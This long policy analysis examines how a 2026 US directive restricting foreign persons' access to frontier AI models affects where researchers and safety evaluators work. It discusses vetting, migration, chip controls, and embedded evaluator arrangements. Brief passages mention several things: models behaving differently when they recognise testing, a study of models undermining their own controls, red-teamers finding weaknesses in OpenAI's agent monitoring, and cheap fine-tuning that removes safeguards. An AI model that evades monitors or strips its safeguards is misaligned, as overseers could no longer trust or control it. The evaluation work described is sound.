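The case for vetting is that a person's conduct and contacts indicate risk better than nationality does. If only a few roles involve controlled information, a lab can restrict those roles and let everyone else work. Just Security also predicts that shutting foreigners out would push the best researchers towards foreign competitors, but the article has no figures on researchers who left.

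The US government's approach has been inconsistent. A week before the June directive, a presidential memorandum told security agencies to work with AI companies, possibly including help with vetting staff. According to The Information, as cited by Just Security, officials had also suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

Vetting alone wouldn't have satisfied the June directive, which required a licence for every foreign person, even those the company knew well. Vetting can replace exclusion only if the government controls particular information or accepts vetting as grounds for a licence. The government came close to the second approach on 26 June, when it partially lifted the directive and let approved organisations give Mythos 5 to their foreign staff.

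Cost is a bigger problem for small employers than for large ones. A university group of six can't hire export lawyers the way a company with thousands of employees can, so it may avoid hiring a Chinese citizen. Delay is a problem for employers of any size, because if a licence took six months, a researcher could spend that time waiting while her colleagues moved on to the next model.

Privacy law is another obstacle to screening candidates. In California, an employer that hires an outside investigator has to tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get her written consent and let her request the report. A witness told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. But a researcher turned down that way might never learn why, or be able to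 correct a mistake.

Vetting also doesn't eliminate suspicion based on nationality. The rules that Just Security takes as a model list continuing contact with nationals of certain countries as a warning sign. A Chinese citizen who calls her parents in Chengdu every week has such contact. Reviewers can treat family calls as harmless, but Chinese researchers will still have to explain themselves more often than, for example, Canadians.

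Some researchers may leave the United States because they face suspicion there. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu moved from the University of California, Los Angeles to China in 2020, after his identity had become a source of suspicion, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. But China also offered him a lavishly funded institute, so his case doesn't show how much the suspicion mattered.

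### Why companies can't leave but researchers can

A company could in principle move to where researchers are if they can't come to it, and an Austrian minister has proposed that Anthropic move. The US government could probably stop such a move, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and models. Taking advanced AI chips out of the country counts as an export even if their owner doesn't change, so the government can forbid it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president block transactions involving foreigners if he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither step requires approval from Congress. The company also couldn't leave secretly, because it would need to move millions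 of chips and smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time.

A company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. But the US government could press chipmakers not to supply it, and any international bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to turn it away. Redwood found no good estimates of where each company's computing power is, but inferred that most is in the United States because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres there. The argument would be weaker for a company with much of its capacity already abroad, though it would still need new chips.

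The courts might not help the company either. Redwood points out that the recent ruling against Trump's tariffs concerned taxes, not outright restrictions. The Massachusetts judge also struck down the H-1B fee as a tax, so neither ruling suggests that a court would let a company ship its chips abroad.

Very little of this applies to a single researcher, who has no data centre to move. The emergency powers law also exempts transactions that are an ordinary part of travel, and Redwood accepts that people could probably leave with their own money. They couldn't legally take a company's secret code or its model's parameters. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign employer could also require a licence, though the government would struggle to police what someone remembers.

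Redwood doubts that this remembered expertise would be enough to compete with American labs. But a founder can fall short of that and still build a useful substitute, as Yang Zhilin did with Kimi.

Five colleagues can resign together without causing a national crisis, and they can rent enough chips abroad to study an open-weight model. But to train a frontier model, they would face the same chip shortage as a company that had fled. An American who leaves a frontier lab to protest an access rule will therefore usually have a worse model to work with in her next job. A foreign colleague who has already lost access under the rule has less to lose by leaving.

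## Whether the moves add up to concentration or dispersal

The argument's fourth premise is that researchers' moves after an access restriction have a net direction. Visas, exit bans and licences reduce how many researchers can move. Of those who still can, some may go towards the country with the best models and others away from it.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, country A holds the frontier models and has 600 of the 1,000 researchers, B has 250 and C has 150. The concentration index, which is the sum of each country's squared share, is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445.

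Suppose country A's companies refuse model access to anyone outside the country. This place rule draws five researchers to A from B and three from C. Suppose instead that A bars foreign persons from using the models, wherever they live. Under this nationality rule, 20 researchers leave A, 12 for B and eight for C.

The nationality rule may also deter people who haven't arrived yet. Suppose A normally takes in 50 new researchers a year, just enough to replace those who retire or leave. Under the rule, ten of the 50 go elsewhere each year, six to B and four to C.

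| Case | A | B | C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 600 | 250 | 150 | 0.445 |
| Place rule | 608 | 245 | 147 | 0.451 |
| Nationality rule, departures only | 580 | 262 | 158 | 0.430 |
| Nationality rule, three years of diverted newcomers only | 570 | 268 | 162 | 0.423 |
| Nationality rule, both effects | 550 | 280 | 170 | 0.410 |

Researchers become slightly more concentrated under the place rule and more dispersed under the nationality rule. The number of diverted newcomers matches the number of departures after two years and exceeds it in the third.

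Each move changes the index by about twice the difference between the two countries' shares, divided by the number of researchers. A move from A to B lowers it by 2 × (0.60 − 0.25) / 1,000, or 0.0007. Whether a move concentrates or disperses researchers therefore depends on which country already has more of them, not on which has the models.

In the example, A has both the most researchers and the best models, but in reality China has more researchers and the United States has the best models. By the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 counts, the index would rise by about 0.0014 if 100 researchers left the United States for China, and fall by about 0.0059 if they left for Britain. A nationality rule would therefore disperse researchers if more than about a fifth of those leaving chose Britain over China. If a place rule drew researchers from China to the United States, that would also count as dispersal,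 because China has more of them.

All of these effects are too small to detect in existing data. The two published sets of workplace shares for 2022 differ enough to change the index by 0.034, more than twice the effect of the 20 departures in the example.

### Which inputs the evidence can narrow

Earlier evidence suggests that 20 departures is too high an estimate. In the Carnegie cohort of Chinese-trained researchers, about 2.3% left American institutions each year. At that rate, 14 of A's 600 researchers would leave in an ordinary year, so 20 more would well over double the number. Those 20 would also all have to be foreign persons, so if A had 200 foreign persons, a tenth of them would have to leave. About the same share of the Russian scientists who kept publishing after the Soviet collapse went abroad, and they had lost far more than access to an AI model.

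The number of foreign persons is uncertain, but it is at most 420 out of 600, based on CSET's figure of 70% for foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers.

The place rule in the example attracts eight of the 400 researchers outside A, or 2%. That is probably too high as well. The Diamond synchrotron attracted no established scientists on balance, even though they didn't need visas to move nearer to it.

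The yearly intake matters most, but the evidence on it is the weakest. The rough estimate earlier suggests that the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States grew by about 60% between 2022 and 2025, or about 17% a year. A's intake of 50 is only 8% of its researchers, so the example may understate how many newcomers a rule could divert. But many new authors are Americans, or foreigners who had already been in the country for years.

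The closest figure for the share of newcomers diverted is the 18% of international students who said a four-year visa limit would definitely have kept them away. That limit threatened their right to finish a degree, so losing access to one company's models should divert well under a fifth of newcomers. A lasting nationality rule would probably scatter researchers a little, mainly by diverting newcomers.

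### Three views of what denial does

Supporters and critics of restrictions expect different results. Shortly before the June order, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, defended export controls in his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). Alvin Wang Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser of Four Corners Analysis criticised the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Two days after the order, Anastasia Stasenko and Pierre-Carl Langlais, who help run the European AI lab Pleias, argued in *EU AI* (Stasenko and Langlais, 2026) that Europe's main problem is a lack of practice in training models.

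| Premise | Denial preserves the lead | Denial helps rivals | Others lack training skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It shuts out particular people | Yes for chips, with heavy leakage | Yes, including most engineers at US labs | Yes, everyone in Europe who relied on the models |
| 2. The loss is large after substitutes | Yes for chips | No, Chinese models are at or near the frontier | Large for firms that rent models, but access alone wouldn't teach them to build one |
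| 3. People respond by moving | Not discussed | Customers switch; no figures on researchers | People would have to join a lab to learn (implied) |
| 4. The moves have a net direction | Towards the leader (implied) | Towards rivals | Towards countries with many labs (implied) |

### Whether denial strengthens the leader's pull

Feith's testimony is much more about chips than models. He expects computing power to decide the contest between the United States and China, and he cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He wants Congress to act against Chinese labs that copy American models through distillation or theft, but he also wants American companies to "export confidently to allies and trusted partners". The June order cut off Canada and Britain, so his testimony doesn't support it.

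He also doesn't claim that restrictions attract researchers. A supporter could add that people who want to train large models go where the chips are, so keeping chips from China makes American labs more attractive. Some evidence supports this. Professors who joined AI companies often cited computing power as a reason, and 87 of the 100 Chinese-trained researchers in the Carnegie cohort were still at American institutions in 2025.

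But China's share of NeurIPS authors kept rising while the chip controls were in force, so any pull they created was too weak to reverse the trend. The data can't rule out that its share would have risen even more without the controls.

The argument is even weaker for models than for chips, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, while China's best substitutes for Nvidia's chips are far worse than the originals. If the restriction is based on nationality, it also denies access to the foreigners it would need to attract.

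### Whether denial helps rivals

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that because customers build their own products on AI models, other governments and companies will look for alternatives if the US government can cut off access overnight. They say the most available alternatives are Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The national models of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen.

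Nearly all of this evidence is about customers. A bank in São Paulo that switches from Claude to Qwen doesn't cause any researcher to move. The rise on OpenRouter also began long before the June order, and OpenRouter's figures leave out the many companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that the order locked most of the labs' engineers out of their own models. Like much of the commentary on the order, this confuses foreign-born people with foreign persons. At a lab with 100 engineers, 70 of them born abroad, the order would bar most of the engineers only if at least 51 of those 70 were foreign persons.

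Using their argument to predict migration has a more basic problem. As Chinese models get closer to the frontier, customers can switch to them more easily, but the access gap also shrinks. A researcher in Toronto who can download a nearly equivalent model has little reason to move. Restrictions could therefore cost American companies a lot of business without causing the United States to lose many researchers.

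### Whether chip controls sped up China's progress

Graylin and Rosenwasser also call the chip controls "a cautionary tale". They write that after three years of tightening, the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, and models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They suggest that the controls may have caused this by forcing China to develop cheaper, more self-sufficient technology.

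Feith thinks the controls have worked. According to figures he cites, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's latest chip still lags behind one that Nvidia released in 2022.

Both claims can be true, because one is about models and the other about chips. Chinese labs could fall further behind in chips and still catch up in models if they used their chips more efficiently, trained their models on American models' answers, or got American chips by other routes.

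Feith's best point against the backfire theory is that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so Chinese success in a controlled industry doesn't prove that the controls caused it. But those industries don't show what controls did to AI. He also treats Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages as a sign that the controls are hurting Chinese companies. They probably are, but a shortage can slow a lab this year and still push it to find methods that help it later. As described earlier, Chinese research shifted after the controls towards compressing models and running them efficiently. That fits the backfire theory, though it doesn't show that the labs gained more than they lost.

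The answer depends on how far behind China would be if the controls had never existed. Suppose its best models trail by six months. The controls set China back if those models would otherwise have trailed by three months and helped it if they would have trailed by nine, but the observed lag is six months either way.

It is also hard to say how strict the controls were in practice. Feith cites estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. Chinese firms also rented chips in data centres abroad, and for months their foreign subsidiaries could apparently buy the newest ones through a loophole.

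The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese labs from buying it. Some of China's recent chip shortage may therefore be its own government's choice.

The evidence shows that the controls did not stop Chinese labs from closing much of the gap in models, but not that the controls sped the labs up. If restrictions on models have similar kinds of effects, they should do less harm and give labs less incentive to innovate than the chip controls did, because a lab can find a close substitute for a model much more easily than for chips.

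### Whether other countries lack skill

Stasenko and Langlais argue that renting American models was never going to give Europe the ability to build its own. They describe frontier training as a continuous process in which a lab uses its existing models to select data, create practice environments and check answers for the next model. A team that stops training loses its know-how, and more computing power won't bring it back. They count about ten competitive labs in the United States, about ten in China and at most one in Europe.

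If they are right, an engineer in Lyon who wants to learn to train frontier models has to work somewhere that trains them, because using Claude over the internet wouldn't teach her much of what she needs. Skilled people would then gather in the United States and China with or without access restrictions. A nationality rule might even reduce the concentration in America, since she would learn less at a lab there that wasn't allowed to show her its best model.

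*The Humiliating Lie Behind Europe’s Technological Decline* (2026), a blog post based on an analysis by the think tank Bruegel, argues instead that Europe has plenty of talent and ideas but too little computing power and capital. Its example is Mistral, Europe's best-known AI lab, which trained its flagship models on Microsoft's cloud.

The two explanations overlap, because a team needs money and chips to get practice. Stasenko and Langlais themselves say that Europe's public supercomputers are the only place where Europeans have built real expertise in large-scale training. That suggests computing power can produce skill if the same people use it year after year. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, agrees that Europe needs more computing power but doubts this alone would make it competitive.

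Stasenko and Langlais's account implies that access matters more than they say. If labs use models to build the next models, a European lab without access to the best model has worse tools for building its own. It can use Chinese open-weight models instead, but Stasenko and Langlais worry that European labs already depend on those too much.

### New models and national projects after June 2026

AI work can also shift between countries without anyone moving. If an engineer in Munich stops building products on Claude and starts training a German model, no migration record changes, but Germany has one more person with experience training models.

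Some developers quickly used the June order in their marketing. The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it promoted as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so work on it must have started before the order.

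Szczepanski (2026) pointed out in *Fable 5* that the order came just days after the European Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty. She argued that Europe had plenty of strategies and plans but lacked technological results.

The largest new plan for a research lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing power with private investment, including €800 million that companies have committed over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in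 the second quarter of 2027.

That is a small sum for frontier AI. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimated that a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre, would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. EFAI's early research will probably cover AI agents and reinforcement learning, judging by MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, which describes plans for a non-profit lab with a similar name, European Frontier AI. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a contest that offers teams up to €25 million each and aims to produce up to three new frontier labs (*What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*).

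Eight companies, including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral, presented joint AI projects at the Paris summit where EFAI was launched. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said there that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was riskiest (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). So restrictions are part of the official case for spending. But Kitson (2026) reports in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* that the companies had been coordinating since February 2025 and that their funding plans weren't final.

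Other European money is also still to come. The EU is offering public funding for seven large AI computing centres, but it won't choose the winners until early 2027, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. A planned €50 billion technology fund depends on private investors, and Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that Brussels tends to miss its targets when it relies on private money.

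Canada's deal with Cohere includes a more specific promise about jobs. On 29 October the Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company in stages. In return, Cohere will keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030 and commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure (Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere* (2026)). The government's stake is part of a funding round that could reach $7 billion, according to Potter's *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (2026).

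A thousand jobs would be a lot for the field, since the 2025 NeurIPS count found only 706 authors working in Europe outside the UK. Most of Cohere's new staff presumably won't be researchers at that level. Still, the jobs could matter to Canada. *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) describes how the country's research shaped modern AI while its biggest developers grew abroad.

Cohere's expansion was also under way before the order. It had announced a merger with the German company Aleph Alpha in April (Karadeglija (2026), *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). The two companies signed an agreement in September that still needed regulators' approval (Potter (2026), *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*).

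By early December 2026 the announcements had produced promises of money, much of it conditional or spread over years. None included a count of researchers already hired. The June order may have enlarged or sped up the projects, but it can't have started those already under way. If the projects hire on a large scale, they could eventually affect where researchers live more than the order did, because secure jobs and research money attract scientists more than access to a tool does.

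### How long a restriction lasts

A researcher deciding whether to move has to guess how long a restriction will last. The Toronto researcher in the earlier example would spend $60,000 to move to Boston and regain access worth $10,000 a year. If a place rule has a 50% chance of ending each year, it will last two years on average, so she can expect $20,000 worth of access. If the chance is 10%, the average is ten years and she can expect $100,000 worth. The move pays for itself only if the chance is below about 17%.

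A mild rule that looks permanent can therefore move more people than a strict one that looks temporary. If regaining access were worth $5,000 a year to her, and the rule had a 5% chance of ending each year, she could expect to gain $100,000 by moving.

Governments and companies deciding which models to depend on may want a substitute even when no restriction is in force, because suddenly losing access could stop their work. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the trust lost in June to be hard to rebuild, even though the government reversed the order. They note that Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they can "control their fate".

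Unpredictable rules therefore favour building at home over moving. If the Toronto researcher moves to Boston to use a model, she could lose access again when the next order restricts it by nationality, but no later order can remove an open-weight model that she runs on her own university's computers.

In the invented example, a three-week restriction would have almost no effect by itself. But if fear of another restriction led five of A's 50 newcomers to go elsewhere each year, three to B and two to C, the index would fall from 0.445 to 0.434 after three years. This would happen even if A never imposed another restriction and none of its researchers left because of the threat.

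## Where people who can do AI safety work end up

The argument's fifth premise is that when researchers move, the ability to do AI safety work moves with them. A researcher keeps her skills, but what she can do with them depends on which models her new employer can access, and some kinds of safety work need much deeper access than others.

### What each kind of safety work requires

| Access | Safety work it allows | Where people can do it |
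|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Studying how a model works inside (interpretability), training experiments, tests of the open models themselves | Anywhere with enough chips |
| Ordinary use of a released model | Tests of its behaviour, such as whether it deceives users | Wherever the company offers it |
| An unreleased model | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | At the company, or at an evaluator it approves |
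| A company's internal records and staff | Checks on how it trains, monitors and uses its models | Mostly in the company's offices |
| A closed model's parameters | Interpretability on the strongest models, protecting them from theft | At the company |

The first two rows cover a lot of work that a researcher can do without living near an AI company. In early 2025 METR evaluated the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without their developer's involvement, according to a list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A team in Nairobi with enough chips could have done the same. METR evaluated GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 at about the same time, but in partnership with the companies that made them.

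Results from an open-weight model may not hold for a stronger one, though. If a training method stops Qwen from deceiving its users, someone still has to check whether it works on Claude.

Testing a model from outside also misses some risks. Apollo Research, an evaluator founded in London that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

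Evaluators can study these risks only if a company gives them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. In another project, listed in METR's *Updates*, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, which they could not have done with an ordinary ChatGPT account. They found several new weaknesses.

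Moving to Boston would therefore change little for the Toronto researcher from earlier. She would have the same released and open-weight models in both cities, unless a place rule excluded Canada. In either city, she would need a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

### Who can do this work now

The safety teams inside AI companies have the deepest access to frontier models. There seems to be no comparable count of their staff, but most of them work where the companies have offices, mainly in San Francisco and London.

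Some governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, and its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model. It named both government bodies among its partners, along with METR, Apollo and the firm Pattern Labs. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law.

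The independent evaluators are small but growing. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its risk assessments, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Very few outsiders have deep access to frontier models. The two teams whose size is public, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, have six people each. Either team would lose a sixth of its staff if one person resigned, whereas the United States would lose less than 3% of its 2025 NeurIPS authors if 100 of them left. National totals of AI researchers are therefore a poor guide to who can check the strongest models.

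### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR evaluators access much like that of its own employees. They have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

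Better access has not made the published evidence more complete, because evaluators who see more also see more that the company has reason to keep private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. Anthropic could have blocked the review entirely, but it redacted nothing. METR saw far more for its November assessment of Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

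METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can then see where the gaps are, but they can't check the conclusions. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give it the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote to the committee on 4 December that the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

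In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

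In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these agreements but points out that they fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the access of an employee.

Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners, but a bank can't send its examiners away. Anthropic's control over access is the more serious problem, because a more independent evaluator would face it too.

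Under the new agreements, an evaluator's location also matters more. A team in London can test an early version of a model over the internet, but it can't read internal records or question staff as easily. OpenAI's assessors work on site. An evaluator from London who wants the deepest access may therefore need an American visa, even if she doesn't plan to emigrate.

### Whether the June directive interrupted safety work

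For two weeks, the June 2026 directive barred any foreign safety researchers at Anthropic from using the company's newest models. There is no public information on how much work this delayed. A foreign researcher studying how Mythos 5 behaved without its usual safeguards would have had to stop or leave the work to American colleagues, but research on Opus 4.8 could have continued.

The order's worldwide licence requirement also covered evaluators abroad, so the UK AI Security Institute would have needed a licence to test the two models. There seems to be no public account of whether it was testing them at the time or had to stop.

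American evaluators may have lost access, since Anthropic shut the models off for all its customers. The order didn't cover other companies' models, and METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, while the restriction on Fable 5 was still in force. Restricting one company's models halts only the outside safety work that needs them.

### Why nationality rules fall hardest on weapons tests

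A nationality rule can affect some safety tests even when no order covers the model itself. Suppose an evaluator asks an unreleased model how to make a nerve agent. Export law doesn't control what she learns if the model fails, but a successful answer may be controlled technology, which the lab may need a licence to show to a foreign person.

Before a model answers, the lab has to decide whether a researcher may read the answer. According to Just Security, the lab can't always predict whether an answer will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or the stricter ones for military technology, so it may have to keep Chinese citizens out of some tests. Tests of whether a model flatters or deceives its users rarely raise the problem, because the answers contain nothing about weapons.

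Excluding a few people can weaken a safety team by much more than their share of its headcount. In a hypothetical team of 12 evaluators, three know enough chemistry to run the weapons tests, and one of those three is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa. Excluding her removes a twelfth of the team but a third of its chemists. She could still help design the tests while a colleague reads the answers, but she would find it hard to improve a test without seeing its results.

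The problem gets worse as models improve, because a stronger model gives more answers that the law controls. Labs will then need skilled evaluators most for the tests that are hardest to open to foreigners. Licence exceptions for partner countries may let British or Canadian evaluators take part in these tests more easily than Chinese ones.

### The case for concentrating safety work

If access restrictions drew safety researchers to the companies and countries with the strongest models, those researchers could test the models directly and warn the people who build them. They could also find problems during training, when fixing them may be easier.

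Concentration would also leave fewer places to protect. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run up charges on public AI models, according to METR (2026). In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. It already limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by code name (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

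The chance of a serious breach grows with the number of places that hold something worth stealing. As an invented example, if each place has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one is about 6% with three places and 33% with 20. An evaluator who sends questions to a model over the internet has no copy of its parameters, so a thief who breaks into her computer can't take the model. Governments could therefore add many evaluators abroad without adding many places from which someone could steal a frontier model.

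Researchers who work near the company that controls their access to a model may also find it harder to criticise that company. If they share methods, friends and an office building with its staff, they may overlook the same problems.

### The case for spreading it

A dangerous flaw is more likely to be caught when more teams look for it, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each team has a 40% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, three teams will all miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if half of each team's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss it about 21% of the time. Three teams trained in the same city by the same people would therefore be less likely to catch a flaw than three with different backgrounds.

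Dispersal would also give more governments their own experts. A parliament that can't see the evidence behind an American evaluator's report has to trust it or find someone who can test the model. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards while there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If she is right, more experts abroad would help only if they can also see the evidence.

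The main objection is that the same skills can help people build dangerous models. Someone who can draw out a model's hidden abilities for a test can also do it for other reasons. But evaluators don't usually learn to train a frontier model from scratch, so they pose less of this risk when they move to another country than researchers from a lab's training team do.

A nationality rule probably wouldn't spread safety work very widely. Researchers who left would tend to go where they could find jobs, colleagues and chips. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how all three are scarce in most of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, whose researchers often leave for richer countries. Britain or Canada might gain evaluators, while Kenya would probably gain few or none.

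### The Open-Weight Paradox

Some people also want to restrict open-weight models, the substitute that researchers outside the labs rely on most. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this could make AI less safe because, if governments don't offer a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where officials can see less of what they do.

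The evidence for this displacement is uneven. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which shows that determined buyers evade controls on hardware. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that their employees used banned AI tools. Most of those employees probably wanted help with their work, so the figure is weak evidence about people who would use a model to cause serious harm.

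A restriction can reduce harm even if it pushes some people to other models. For example, if 100 people would misuse a model, a restriction might stop 60 of them while the other 40 switch to unmonitored models and succeed. Without the restriction, all 100 would use monitored models. The restriction would therefore reduce harm if monitoring would have caught fewer than 60 of them, and increase it if monitoring would have caught more. Gomes has no estimates of these numbers, and accepts that restrictions can reduce some real risks.

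Gomes also points out that restricting downloads doesn't stop people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Researchers did this with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the attack worked on a closed OpenAI model as well as an open-weight one. However, both models are now very old, and a company can block a customer who tries this, while nobody can block someone who has already downloaded the parameters.

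The paper mainly proposes governing the chips instead of the models. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs, prevent unauthorised copies of the most capable models from running, and check in regularly with a licensing authority. An international body would oversee the system, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities.

The proposal could take many years to have much effect, because older chips would keep working without the new features. Most existing secure-computing systems also run on ordinary processors, which in one test were on average 12 times slower than AI chips at running language models. A record of how much computing someone used doesn't show whether the resulting model is dangerous. The proposal could also create a new kind of access restriction, since a government that controlled the licences could switch off another country's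 chips. Gomes proposes requiring several governments to agree first.

A smaller proposal in the paper matters more for where safety work can happen. Governments would fund national institutions able to attack models to find weaknesses and check whether the models operate within agreed limits. A researcher in Brasília could then do this work without emigrating. But unless AI companies cooperated, her institution could test only open-weight models and those the companies had released in Brazil.

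### Getting access without moving

Companies and governments already have several ways to give a researcher access without asking her to emigrate.

| Arrangement | Does she have to travel? | What she can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised remote access | No | An unreleased model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning |
| A job at a government institute with an agreement | No, if her own country has one | Whatever the agreement covers |
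| A temporary posting inside a company | Yes, for weeks or months | Models, records and staff within the agreed scope |
| Shared testing software | No | Open-weight and released models |

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, according to *Strengthening safety with external testing*. This kind of supervised remote access is the easiest arrangement to extend abroad, because the company can limit which questions an evaluator asks, record the answers and end the access at any time. Such access works well for measuring what a model can do, but poorly for finding out how the company trained it.

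Institutes can pool their access and skills. METR, for example, is partnering with the UK AI Security Institute and belongs to a consortium that NIST set up. It has also publicly released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Such software lets a new institute start work sooner, but the institute still has to get the models elsewhere.

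Under most of these arrangements, access doesn't depend on where a person lives, but it still depends on nationality. A rule like the June directive would require a licence for a Canadian evaluator whether she tested a restricted model from Toronto, joined a Canadian institute or spent four months in San Francisco. Only her work on open-weight models and other companies' models would be unaffected.

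The US government could solve much of this by agreeing to exempt named evaluators and allied institutes before it next restricts a model. British testers could then keep checking the model during the weeks when officials were most worried about it. Safety researchers in London would also have one less reason to move.
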